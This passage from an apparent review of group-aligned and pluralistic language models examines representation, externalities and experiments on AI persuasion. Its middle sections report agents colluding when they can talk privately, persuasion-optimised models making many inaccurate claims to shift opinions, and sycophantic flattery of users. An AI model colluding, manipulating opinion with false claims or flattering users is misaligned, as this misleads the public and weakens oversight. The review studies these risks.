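*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* uses automated scoring throughout. Its method still outscored the competing methods with two other judging models and a stricter threshold. This supports the ranking of the methods more than their absolute scores.

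Another weakness of coverage is that a model can raise it by listing every conceivable position. Wu and Bodhwani therefore pair it with validity, the share of the views in a reply that people actually support. Coverage may also depend on who is asking. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026), which takes its reference views from real discussions, found that models covered fewer of them when the prompt revealed what the user believed.

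### What researchers have tested

Wu and Bodhwani collected 70 works on pluralistic alignment and closely related subjects. Only 29 met their conditions for a table that matches each kind of pluralism with the people whose opinions define success. Some works appear in more than one cell, which gives 38 entries:

| | Whole population | Country or region | Subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overton | 4 | 0 | 0 |
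| Steerable | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Distributional | 3 | 10 | 5 |

No eligible study tested whether a reply covers the range of views within a particular country or subgroup, so two of the cells are empty. An evaluator could check whether a model gives the usual answer among motorists, but would find no established test of whether it also presents the views of motorists who disagree. The third empty cell matters less because people who ask for a perspective usually name something narrower than a whole population.

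The counts depend on the survey's rules. Wu and Bodhwani excluded works that define their targets only by values, online communities or invented personas, and they found candidates through keyword searches and citations. The works were coded only once, without a second coder, and one entry could belong under a different kind of pluralism. Wu and Bodhwani don't claim that nobody has studied the missing combinations.

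### Who may speak for a group?

Before any of these tests can be run, someone has to decide which groups to measure and who belongs to them. One can object that researchers have no standing to decide this. A survey may count as motorists both a driving enthusiast and a nurse who drives because no bus runs at night. Both might oppose car-free streets, but the nurse would change her mind if the city ran a night bus, and neither has agreed to let a model represent motorists.

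The objection is stronger when a group's members disagree. If 30 per cent of the motorists' association favour car-free streets, a model that writes to the council on behalf of motorists to oppose such streets will argue against those members in their own name. It could report the split instead, but the association may want a letter that takes a side. Another difficulty is that people belong to more than one group. A taxi driver who cycles at weekends may answer differently depending on whether she is asked as a driver or as a cyclist.

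More accurate measurement would not fully answer the objection, because a model might match every survey figure without anyone having authorised it to speak for the group. An elected chair, by contrast, may misjudge what members want and still be entitled to speak for them, since they can question her and vote her out.

The main reply is that the default model already suits some people better than others. Refusing to measure groups doesn't make it neutral, and without group data nobody can tell whom it suits. Santurkar and colleagues could identify the groups that OpenAI's post-trained models resembled most only because the pollsters had recorded traits such as party, education and income. Wu and Bodhwani similarly defend group labels as a way to define and audit a reference population, but they reject the assumption that each label has one canonical viewpoint.

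This reply justifies measuring groups, but not letting a model speak for them. An auditor can find that a model misjudges disabled motorists without claiming to represent them, but a model that writes to the council as a disabled motorist does make that claim. Measurement also helps only the groups that someone thought to record.

OvertonBench partly avoids the problem by grouping people according to how they vote on each other's statements. This doesn't require assuming that age or race determines a person's opinion, and the same person can belong to different groups on different questions. But the algorithm still sets the number of groups, and groups based on opinion can't by themselves show whether a model serves low earners worse than high earners. Wu and Bodhwani suggest that datasets should record who proposed each view, who judged it reasonable and where those judges disagreed. Members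 of a group could then dispute a particular choice instead of a score.

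## Why would a model built for one group affect everyone else?

Even if a model represents the motorists' association perfectly, the letters it writes to the council can affect cyclists, who are outside its reference population. When Conitzer and colleagues discuss whose feedback should shape a system, they start from everyone the system will affect. For the motorists' model, that could be the whole city, although only motorists use it.

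### Direct and social alignment

*Aligned with Whom* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes direct alignment from social alignment, which the word "alignment" often blurs. A system has direct alignment if it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, the person or organisation that creates and controls it. It has social alignment if its goals fit the broader goals of society, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects. A system can have direct alignment without social alignment when it has externalities and the people who benefit don't compensate those it harms.

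In one example, a developer named Mark has a recommendation model that keeps people on a social network for as long as possible and also increases political polarisation. The example has two versions, with the same software and the same effects. In the first, Mark is dismayed, so direct alignment has failed because he gave the system too narrow a goal. In the second, he finds out about the polarisation and carries on. The system then does what its operator wants, and the failure is one of social alignment.

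Making a model follow its operator more closely therefore won't necessarily protect outsiders. In *Position: 'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) similarly distinguish doing what users or developers want from not worsening undesirable social trends. They add that social harm can come from a system's competence as well as its incompetence. Better data will improve the association's letters if they are bad because the model has learned a stereotype of motorists, but it may make things worse for cyclists if they lose out because the letters are persuasive.

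A socially aligned system can still have externalities. Korinek and Balwit accept that people disagree too much for society to have a complete ranking of outcomes. People may generally agree that A is better than both B and C, but not on how B compares with C. Korinek and Balwit call a system socially misaligned when its choices contradict the part of the ranking on which people generally agree. Most residents, including most motorists, presumably think that nobody should send the council letters from people who don't exist, but they disagree about car-free streets. By this definition, a model that invents residents is socially misaligned, but one that argues honestly for cars is not, even if cyclists lose as a result.

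Korinek and Balwit give the example of two corporations whose AI systems compete for customers. Each system serves its own company's workers, shareholders and suppliers and takes business from the other company. Society permits such competition as long as it is lawful and benefits consumers, so both systems can be socially aligned despite the large losses they cause. Korinek and Balwit also remark that small groups usually agree on more than large ones. This makes a small group an attractive target for a model's developers, but outsiders may dispute the additional points of agreement.

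### Assistant, user, developer and society

The operator of a group-aligned model may be neither the company that built it nor the person typing the question. Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling, in a chapter of *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), therefore describe alignment as a relationship among four parties: the assistant, the user, the developer and society. They call an assistant misaligned if it disproportionately favours

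- the assistant at the expense of the user or of society,
- the developer at the expense of the user or of society,
- the user at the expense of society, or
- society at the expense of the user.

They add cases that benefit nobody, such as an accident that harms the user or an unfair system that gives no one an advantage.

The most obvious risk of the motorists' model is that it favours its users at society's expense. Gabriel and Keeling want assistants to be "loyal but not too loyal" to their users, and warn that developers may neglect non-users, especially when the risk of harm is diffuse. The last item on the list is the opposite risk, favouring society at users' expense. A city that made every assistant support its transport plan could be doing this to motorists.

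The developer has interests too. A company that earns more when members use the model more often may train it to keep them indignant about cyclists, which serves neither the members nor the cyclists. According to *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026), alignment research has neglected the relationship between developers and users, although the developer chose every feature the user encounters and can change any of them later. An association that commissions a model from an outside company depends on that company in the same way.

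One member of a group may use the assistant in a way that harms others in the group, so Gabriel and Keeling distinguish a single user from the community of users. It is also unsettled what counts as favouring someone "disproportionately". They look to principles for an answer, but then ask who should choose the principles and on what basis.

### How the effects reach outsiders

Some models affect outsiders by acting, and AI agents make this easier because they can browse the web, buy things and send messages with little supervision. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) gives the example of an agent that runs an online business for its owner. It might charge some customers unfairly high prices or buy products that do great environmental damage. The owner may be pleased, but the customers and the people who live with the damage had no say in the agent's instructions.

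Even harmless acts can cause trouble when they become easy. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, points out that institutions rely on the fact that dealing with them takes effort. Anyone could send hundreds of comments to a public consultation, but few people had the time. If the motorists' model drafts an individual, truthful letter for each of 5,000 members, no single letter breaks a rule. But the council's two planning officers can't read them all, and a handwritten note from a resident in a wheelchair may go unread.

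A model that never acts can still affect outsiders through its users, who take what they learn from it into elections, juries and school boards. *Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) argues that harms to individuals can accumulate across society. A model that confirms one user's prejudices mainly harms that user's understanding. If millions of people have such models, society may become more divided and some harmful prejudices more acceptable. This argument depends on models changing what people believe, which persuasion experiments can test.

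If models do change beliefs, the usual measures of fit become harder to interpret. Großmann notes that an AI system can influence the preferences that people later use to judge it. Suppose 60 per cent of the association's members oppose car-free streets and the model always argues against such streets. After a year, 80 per cent of members are opposed. In a new survey, the model would appear to represent the association better, although only the members have changed.

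People can also lose shared information without anyone believing anything false. Suppose the council publishes a long traffic study. The motorists' model summarises the figures on journey times, which its users care about, while the cyclists' model summarises the figures on injuries. Both summaries are accurate, but at the public hearing the two groups have no facts in common to argue from, and everyone else has to wait while they explain their figures to each other. Kirk and colleagues expect personalised models to give people less varied information, and cite social media research which found that selective feeds lead users to overestimate how many others share their views.

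Finally, models that serve different groups may have to deal with one another. Kolt considers a case in which a customer's agent negotiates a price with the seller's agent, and the same company built and runs both agents. He expects that policymakers will have to address collusion as well as conflict. Either can harm outsiders. For example, the motorists' and shopkeepers' agents might agree on a plan for the city centre that suits both groups because it moves traffic to a street where neither has members.

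Großmann writes that alignment "does not compose", meaning that good behaviour by each system doesn't guarantee good behaviour by all of them together. He cites a study by Shen and colleagues of models trained to follow the written principles that Anthropic uses for its assistant Claude. Organisations made up of several such agents achieved business goals better than single agents but did worse on ethical criteria. In another study he cites, by Nakamura and colleagues, agents with a shared goal sometimes began to work against each other when they could communicate privately, although their discussions of collusion did not always lead to it. Großmann acknowledges that none of the studies he cites shows that the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. The studies therefore support only the weaker claim that safety training for individual models doesn't reliably carry over to groups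 of them. They also didn't test models that represent rival social groups.

### Risks that don't depend on opinions

Kirk and colleagues list five risks to society from models that adapt to individual users:

- **Access disparities.** People who can't afford or use a good model miss its benefits. The reverse could also happen: wealthy people might keep their human doctors and lawyers while everyone else has to rely on a model.
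- **Polarisation.** People may retreat into groups that share few experiences or facts.
- **Malicious use.** Someone might adapt a model to mass-produce abuse, run frauds tailored to each victim, or push people towards a political view or a brand.
- **Labour displacement.** A model that suits its user better can take over more of other people's work.
- **Environmental harms.** Training, updating and storing many versions of a model takes energy. So does the extra use that a better model attracts.

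The last two can occur even if a model doesn't influence anyone's opinions. A model that uses a lot of energy just to help motorists find parking spaces still harms people who don't drive.

The list identifies possible harms but doesn't estimate how likely or how large they are. Kirk and colleagues, who call it a first version, wrote it before companies had released personalised assistants on a large scale, and they borrowed much of it from research on social media and recommender systems. The list is about models for individuals rather than groups. One model shared by 5,000 motorists should use less energy than 5,000 personal models, but it might divide people more if it gives all its users the same reasons to distrust the same opponents.

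### An invented example in which both groups lose

If these harms are real, groups may still use partisan models even when they see that everyone would be better off without them. An invented example shows why. Two groups of equal size each decide whether to use a partisan model. Each model gives 2 points to every member of the group that uses it and takes 3 points from every member of the other group. If neither group uses one, everyone has 0 points. The table shows the points for each member of group A, then for each member of group B.

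| | B uses no partisan model | B uses one |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses no partisan model** | 0, 0 | −3, +2 |
| **A uses one** | +2, −3 | −1, −1 |

Getting a partisan model moves A from 0 to +2 if B has none, and from −3 to −1 if B has one. A therefore gains either way, and so does B by the same reasoning. Both get one and end at −1, although both would have had 0 if neither had. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise not to use such models would help both groups, but each would gain by breaking it. Groups that deal with each other for years may keep the promise anyway, because each can retaliate.

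More generally, suppose a model gives b points to each member of its own group and takes c points from each outsider. Each group wants a model whenever b is greater than zero, but if both groups have one, both lose when c is greater than b. If c were 1 instead of 3 in the example, both groups would end at +1 and separate models would be a good idea. Tests of faithful representation may provide some evidence about b, since a model that understands its users is probably worth more to them, but they don't measure c.

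Unequal access makes the result worse for the group without a model. If only group A can afford one, members of B end up at −3, which is worse for them than if both groups had a model.

The sizes of the groups also matter to anyone who judges the outcome for society as a whole. Korinek and Balwit describe two common ways of doing this: adding up everyone's welfare, and looking only at the person who is worst off. Let group A be a share p of the population and the only group with a model. The average result is

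2p − 3(1 − p) = 5p − 3

which is positive if A makes up more than 60 per cent of the population. Adding up welfare would then favour a partisan model for the majority, although it puts every member of the minority at −3. Judging by the worst-off person would rule it out.

The example leaves out a possible benefit of having models on both sides. If the cyclists' and motorists' models each find the errors in the other group's letters, the council may reach a better decision than it would have alone. Both groups could then end above zero. Courts rely on a similar idea when they hear a lawyer for each side, though they also have a judge and rules of evidence.

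### Separate restaurants, separate models

Conitzer and colleagues compare having separate models to a party splitting up for dinner, which helps show when separate models work. Splitting up works for the party because people at the Indian restaurant don't have to eat what the others order at the Chinese one, the party has nothing left to decide together, and each person can choose a restaurant based on what they want that evening.

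Models sometimes meet the last of these conditions. Conitzer and colleagues mention that developers could fix the groups in advance, with one system for each country, or collect everyone's feedback first and form groups from it. Forming groups from feedback is closer to choosing a restaurant. People who feel badly served by an existing system could also pool their money and build their own.

The other two conditions often fail. The city has one set of streets, so motorists and cyclists still have to reach a common decision after consulting their separate models. The models may also have to interact, so Conitzer and colleagues conclude that it might be best to avoid having several AI systems with competing goals, or at least to design them to make conflict less likely. Their argument is much weaker against models whose differences only their users notice. If the motorists' model gives short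 answers and the cyclists' model gives long ones, that needn't bring the two groups into conflict.

### When people mind what others' models say

Separate models might also seem to solve Sen's conflict between individual rights and unanimous preferences. Suppose that Prude and Lewd no longer have to share one copy of a racy novel, and that each has an assistant that will write him one if he asks. There are four possible outcomes, because either man, both or neither may get a novel. Keeping to the spirit of the original story, let them rank the outcomes like this, from best to worst:

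- Prude: neither gets one, only Prude, only Lewd, both.
- Lewd: both get one, only Prude, only Lewd, neither.

Each man decides what his own assistant writes. Prude is better off without a novel whatever Lewd does, since he prefers "neither" to "only Prude" and "only Lewd" to "both". Lewd is better off with one whatever Prude does, so only Lewd gets a novel. But both men would prefer that only Prude get one, so individual choice again conflicts with a unanimous preference. The conflict recurs with separate assistants because each man cares more about what the other reads than about what he reads himself.

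If each man cared only about his own assistant, Prude would want no novel, Lewd would want one, and both would get their wish. Separate models therefore resolve Sen's problem only where people don't mind what other people's models say. They may not mind when the subject is recipes or writing style, but they are more likely to mind when it is religion, sex education or what a model tells children about a neighbouring country.

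One answer is that Prude's objection shouldn't count. Gabriel and Keeling report that several commentators on AI implicitly appeal to John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which would let people use AI as they wish unless they harm others. Harm here means an injury to particular people or a setback to important interests in which they have rights. Prude's disapproval is neither, so Lewd can have his novel. A cyclist who objects to the motorists' model because it may make streets more dangerous has a better claim.

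The principle is harder to apply to diffuse effects. If a thousand partisan models each make public debate slightly worse, it may be impossible to identify who was harmed or which model harmed them. Someone can also object on both grounds, disliking the output of a rival group's model and fearing, with good reason, how its users will vote.

### The case against a single model

The practical alternative to partisan models is often one model for everyone. That model has externalities too, unlike the baseline used so far, in which everyone is at 0. It can write thousands of letters to the council, displace workers and affect people who never use it. Kirk and colleagues also worry that if millions of people rely on one assistant, their writing and behaviour will become more alike. When a widely shared model makes a mistake about traffic safety, motorists, cyclists and planning officers may all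 repeat it, and none of them will have a model that gives a different answer.

A single model also concentrates influence in the people who decide how it behaves. Kirk and colleagues call this a "tyranny of the crowdworker", because small numbers of paid annotators supplied much of the data for early assistants. The five most active contractors supplied about half of the data in one OpenAI project, and about 20 workers supplied 80 per cent in one at Anthropic. Kirk and colleagues consider this personalisation too, but to the annotators and the company that writes their instructions. The projects date from 2021 and 2022, so these figures don't describe current models. A larger and more representative sample would reduce the annotators' power, but it could replace their values with those of the majority.

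A shared model can be dangerous even if its operator means well. Korinek and Balwit consider an operator who cares only about society's preferences and builds a system to follow them. If the operator misjudges those preferences, or if they change, the operator becomes a dictator. Korinek and Balwit think this risk is significant wherever no democratic process can correct the mistake. Separate models give people a limited way to correct it, because a group that objects to the shared model can leave it. Kirk and colleagues add that models which learn from their users can keep up with changing norms and represent people whose views a general model leaves out.

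Kolt takes a middle position. He rejects "single-minded loyalty" to one user and wants AI agents to promote a more diverse set of interests. As a precedent, he mentions trustees, whom the law can require to treat several beneficiaries impartially. The comparison fits a city's own assistant better than the motorists' model, because that model does not act on behalf of cyclists. An association that has to use an impartial assistant may also reasonably complain that it has lost its advocate, especially if its opponents can hire human advocates.

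The result of the invented example changes if the shared model isn't neutral. Suppose it leans towards group B, so that members of B start at +1 and members of A at −2. If both groups then switch to partisan models and end at −1, as before, members of A gain one point and members of B lose two. Members of A therefore have a good reason to want separate models, while members of B have a good reason to defend the shared one. Because its answers match their views on most questions, members of B may sincerely believe that it is neutral.

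## What evidence is there that such models change opinion and public debate?

A partisan model would affect elections and public debate through its users mostly by changing what they think. Researchers can test whether it changes their views by giving a model a slant, randomly assigning people to use that model or another, and comparing what the groups believe afterwards.

### Assistants with a hidden slant

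Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided, and the rest used an editor that suggested continuations as they typed. OpenAI's GPT-3 generated the suggestions, with a hidden prompt instructing it to argue either for or against social media. Participants with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the unaided group to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction.

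Part of this was convenience, since people who finished quickly followed the assistant more closely. But opinions moved too. In a survey later in the same session, 45 per cent of those who had used the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35 per cent of the unaided group. Measured on the full answer scale, the two assistants moved opinion by 0.22 and 0.19 standard deviations. Researchers usually call that a small effect, though the average participant spent only about six minutes on the task. *Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests that this may happen because people who write with suggestions on the screen spend less effort recalling their own ideas and more on judging and extending the assistant's.

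Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, tested the effect of conversation rather than suggested text. They had 299 American Democrats and Republicans talk to a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5. In one task, participants played a mayor dividing leftover funds among four services. After talking to the conservative model, Democrats cut education's share of the budget by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' share by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal model raised education's share by 5.0 points and cut public safety's by 6.6. All four shifts differed significantly from those in the neutral group.

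These models influenced people who disagreed with them, whereas a group-aligned model is mostly used by people who agree with it. The other task, on obscure political topics, gives some evidence about such users, because in four of its comparisons the model shared the lean of the participants' party. In two of these, participants who used the model ended up less favourable towards a policy that the other party usually supports than those who used the neutral model. In the other two, Fisher and colleagues found no significant difference. This may be partly because, on topics liberals usually support, the neutral model had already moved both parties in the liberal direction, so the liberal model could add little.

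A chatbot's slant can also change what people ask it. Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024), in *Generative Echo Chamber?*, had Americans research a contested topic, such as universal health care, and then write a short essay. For each person, they measured the gap between the percentage of queries that sought support for the person's existing view and the percentage that sought the opposite. Among 115 participants, this gap averaged 1.5 percentage points with an ordinary search engine and 15 to 16 points with a neutral chatbot that drew on the same articles. In a second experiment, a chatbot that shared the user's opinion raised the gap to 43 points.

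People's attitudes changed much less than their queries. Those who used the agreeing chatbot became 0.27 points more extreme on a six-point scale, compared with no change among those who used the neutral one, but the difference was not quite statistically significant. Sharma and colleagues had reused the neutral group from their first experiment, so they didn't assign people at random between the neutral and slanted chatbots. A chatbot that disagreed with its users did not make their queries significantly more balanced.

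Users often fail to notice a slant they share. Jakesch and colleagues found that only 10 per cent of participants thought the writing assistant's suggestions were unbalanced when it agreed with them, compared with 30 per cent when it disagreed. This makes it more plausible that people who benefit from a biased shared model could sincerely think it neutral. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026), however, most participants correctly judged which way a political chatbot leaned. Noticing a bias may not protect people from it, since Fisher and colleagues found that those who recognised the bias were no less influenced by it.

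### What makes a model persuasive

Those experiments used models from 2022 and 2023. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested newer ones on a much larger scale. In their study, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models, most of which had instructions to persuade them of a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared the final ratings with those of a control group. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and the average condition raised agreement by 9.4 points.

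The table shows how much each change to the model or its instructions added to that effect.

| Change | Points added |
|---|---|
| Choosing replies with a persuasion reward model, open models | 2.32 |
| Choosing replies with a persuasion reward model, commercial models | 0.63 |
| Fine-tuning on earlier successful conversations, open models | 0.26 (not significant) |
| Prompting for facts and evidence instead of just "be persuasive" | 2.29 |
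| Personalising the arguments | 0.43 |
| Ten times as much computation in pretraining | 1.59 |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.50 |

The reward model in this study predicted how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the system generated at least a dozen replies and sent the one with the highest score. This raised the persuasive effect of an open model with eight billion parameters from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o.

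Personalisation made the model little more persuasive, even when it was given people's initial opinions, their reasons and their demographic traits. A partisan model therefore doesn't need much information about its users to persuade them, and similar arguments would probably also persuade people outside the group.

The more persuasive versions were often less accurate. Overall, 81 per cent of the models' checkable claims were accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, the share fell from 78 to 62 per cent when the prompt asked for facts and evidence. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a system with the most persuasive combination of features would shift opinions by 15.9 points and that about 30 per cent of its claims would be inaccurate. The errors seem to be a by-product of making many claims quickly. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but did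 not become more persuasive.

A month after talking to GPT-4o, people retained between 36 and 42 per cent of the immediate effect.

### Models against expert persuaders

A partisan model matters more if it persuades people better than the human advocates a group could otherwise hire. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared models with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants had a text conversation about a British policy with either a person or a model. The table shows how many points each kind of human persuader moved participants, relative to a chat unrelated to politics, and how many more points the models moved them.

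| Human persuaders | Their effect | Models' lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the issues and spent about eight hours preparing. Many then practised against the model and studied the responses it would have generated in their place. They improved slightly, to 9.7 points, but were still 4.1 points behind the model.

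The models replied almost instantly with about 294 words, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited a model to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted very well how persuasive it was, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. Participants' suspicions that their partner had lied were almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false. A model representing motorists might therefore have a large advantage in private chats with voters and a much smaller one at a public hearing where every speaker gets three minutes.

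In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports two studies with 14,779 British adults, in which conversations with models made people more likely to take actions such as signing a real petition with their name and email address.

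In September 2026, the researchers contacted the participants again, five to ten months after most of the policy conversations. Among the 2,782 who answered, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. In the charity experiment, neither effect was detectable after about four and a half months.

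Most of these models had explicit instructions to persuade. An assistant that only reflects its group's views in everyday answers is more like the slanted assistants of 2023 and 2024, and researchers have not tracked the users of those assistants over a period of months.

### Do people choose models that agree with them?

Experiments that randomly assign people to a model can measure its effect on them, but outside the laboratory people choose which model to use. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) describes a companion experiment in which 1,884 Americans evaluated the output of four AI systems and then chose one to help them, with payment for accurate answers. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. The gap between the parties was 10.3 percentage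 points in the first task and 19.9 in a later one with payment. Overall, 71 per cent of participants returned to a model they had previously preferred.

Participants' political party predicted which model they chose, but they may have been responding to a brand or its owner rather than to whether the model agreed with them. Some participants did not see the brand names, and the published estimates imply that about 65 per cent of them still returned to the same model, compared with 77 per cent of those who saw the names. People may return to a model because they like its politics, because they think it is accurate, or out of habit.

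People may want some sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users and support what they already think, but not an unlimited amount. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers 9 per cent higher in quality than non-sycophantic ones and said they were 13 per cent more likely to use the model again. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that people considered an extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than an ordinary one. These findings are compatible because the ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic. A company could therefore gain users by making a model agreeable, then lose them by making it too agreeable.

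### Does agreement harden people's views?

Conlon and Schwardmann also tested this directly with 1,500 participants, who each made ten decisions from a set of 30 that included investing money, sharing it with a stranger and supporting a public policy. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then decided alone, and others decided after talking to a chatbot. The researchers measured polarisation as the gap between the final choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions.

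Conversations with the ordinary chatbot brought people's choices closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, even though it raised 63 per cent more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Choices moved significantly closer together in 10 of the 30 tasks and significantly further apart in only one. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82 per cent expected such conversations to polarise choices. Making the chatbot more sycophantic weakened the convergence, but even then people's choices were no more polarised than without a chatbot.

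The researchers think that a sycophantic answer can still contain considerations the user had overlooked. People who consulted the ordinary chatbot also did better on questions with a correct answer, which supports this explanation. A motorists' model might not have the same effect if its builders trained it to leave out the cyclists' case. Most of the decisions had little to do with party or group loyalty. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, Rathje and colleagues (2025) studied four highly polarised political issues and found that standard models had no effect on attitudes, while models explicitly told to agree or disagree sometimes changed them.

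Agreement can therefore harden views, as the small shift in Sharma and colleagues' experiment also suggests, but not reliably. In the similar, older debate about filter bubbles, critics feared that search engines and social media would show people only what they already believed. Sharma and colleagues note that other researchers found people sought out information they agreed with less often than the theory predicted, and that some looked for opposing views.

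### Conversations that reduce hostility

Models that represent a group can also be useful to people outside it. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), Democrats and Republicans became less hostile to the other party after a ten-minute conversation with a chatbot that represented it. The idea is that people hold exaggerated stereotypes of their opponents, so an accurate portrayal should be enough to contradict them. Similarly, a cyclist who talked to a good model of motorists might think better of them, though a model that caricatured motorists could confirm the cyclist's stereotype.

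*Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) reports that a chatbot's effects on attitudes between groups depend on how the dialogue is set up. One format was a debate in which the chatbot kept trying to win. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) varied both the party a chatbot claimed to belong to and the position it took, and its title suggests that a partisan who takes an unexpected position can reduce polarisation.

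*Synthetic Contact* notes that dialogue with a model can also durably weaken belief in conspiracy theories. But Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 paper cites evidence that models can persuade people to adopt such beliefs. Models can therefore correct or mislead people, depending on what the operator wants and how accurate the model is.

### One model and many similar opinions

Conlon and Schwardmann's result could also support the worry that a shared model makes people more alike, since their chatbot brought opposing choices closer together. Some of that convergence was probably an improvement, because accuracy rose too. Fisher and colleagues' neutral model is a more worrying example because it moved Democrats and Republicans in the same political direction on some topics, even though its builders had given it no slant. Both findings come from single sessions, and neither shows that a population's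 opinions have become more uniform.

However, a single model can give different people different messages. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) tested assistants from six companies with scripted users who were identical except for their stated politics, and found that the assistants' political bias varied with the politics the user stated. Törnberg and colleagues trained small models on feedback labelled with the party of the user who gave it. Mistral-7B then gave Democrats and Republicans different answers to about a fifth of new questions, while another model's answers hardly differed by party. A shared model could therefore divide people in private, and comparing companies' models wouldn't reveal it.

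### From a conversation to a society

The experiments show that a slanted model can change an individual's opinion. Whether such models change a society's opinions also depends on how many people use them, how often, and what else those people hear. Suppose one resident in ten discusses car-free streets with a persuasive model. If the conversation moves each of them by 12.9 points, the city's average rises by 1.3 points. If their shift shrinks to 1.9 points after ten months, the average is up by only 0.2 points. A change that small could decide a close vote, but it would be hard to detect in a poll.

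The calculation assumes that each person has one conversation and doesn't influence their neighbours, and that the cyclists have no model of their own. Weekly conversations could add up to a larger effect, or people could stop listening. A rival model might cancel the effect or make both sides more certain. None of these experiments measured effects on people who never used the model.

Reaching people may also be harder than persuading them. The participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 study were paid volunteers whose conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and few voters may want to spend that long arguing about policy with a chatbot. The researchers add that messages differ far more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are, so a mediocre model with millions of users could have more influence than a highly persuasive one with a few thousand.

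Records of real conversations avoid the artificial setting, but, as *Long-term Measurements* (2026) explains, they aren't designed to show cause and effect. If users of a partisan model become more partisan over a year, the model may have changed them, or people who were already moving that way may have chosen it.

### What simulations of polarisation assume

Some researchers use simulations to study changes that would take years, longer than an experiment can run. Törnberg and colleagues ask whether user feedback could make models diverge. In their scenario, Democrats and Republicans choose different models, each model learns from its own users, and the growing difference attracts more Democrats to one and more Republicans to the other.

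They first tested the learning step by fine-tuning pairs of identical models with DPO on simulated feedback. One copy's feedback was 90 per cent from Democrats and the other's was 90 per cent from Republicans. On 160 new questions that divide the parties, the two copies gave different answers 12 to 41 per cent of the time, depending on the model family. In every run, the average difference was in the expected political direction. With less intensive training, the copies gave different answers 3 to 4 per cent of the time in the two families tested. The simulated users were more uniform than real ones, since every Democrat preferred whichever available answer was most popular among Democrats. This builds flattening into the training data and probably makes the feedback more one-sided than a real audience's would be.

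In the simulation, 5,000 users then chose among four models. Each model moved towards the average feedback of its users, while another term in the equations pulled all the models back towards a common starting point. When the pull of feedback was strong enough relative to the pull back to the starting point, small initial differences grew. When the researchers shuffled the feedback so that models no longer learned from their own users, most of the separation disappeared.

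How strongly users respond to politics is one of the assumptions. For a choice between two models, the researchers used

P(choosing the politically closer model) = σ(2αd)

where 2d is how much closer one model is to the user than the other, on a political scale from −1 to 1, and α is how much the user cares. The experiment with real people shows only how often they chose each model, which fixes α times d but neither number separately. The 10.3-point gap between the parties gives an α of about 1 if d is 0.10 and about 2 if d is 0.05. The larger gap in the later task doubles both figures. Nobody had measured d, so Törnberg and colleagues tried several values. Depending on the value, the models drifted apart or they didn't.

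The simulation can't show what will happen, and Törnberg and colleagues don't claim that it does. Its users choose mainly by political fit, whereas real users also care about price and quality and may have to use whatever their employer provides. The researchers trained models themselves but didn't test whether people would notice and respond to the resulting differences. The simulation also measures how far models and their audiences separate, not whether anyone's opinions change. To find that out, researchers would need records of how companies use feedback and repeated surveys of people who use the models and people who don't.

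## Which group-aligned models are in use, and who limits them?

By late 2026, people could choose assistants made for American conservatives, Catholics or speakers of Southeast Asian languages. Some of these models have affected people who never used them, and companies and governments disagree about who should limit what the models write.

### Political and religious models

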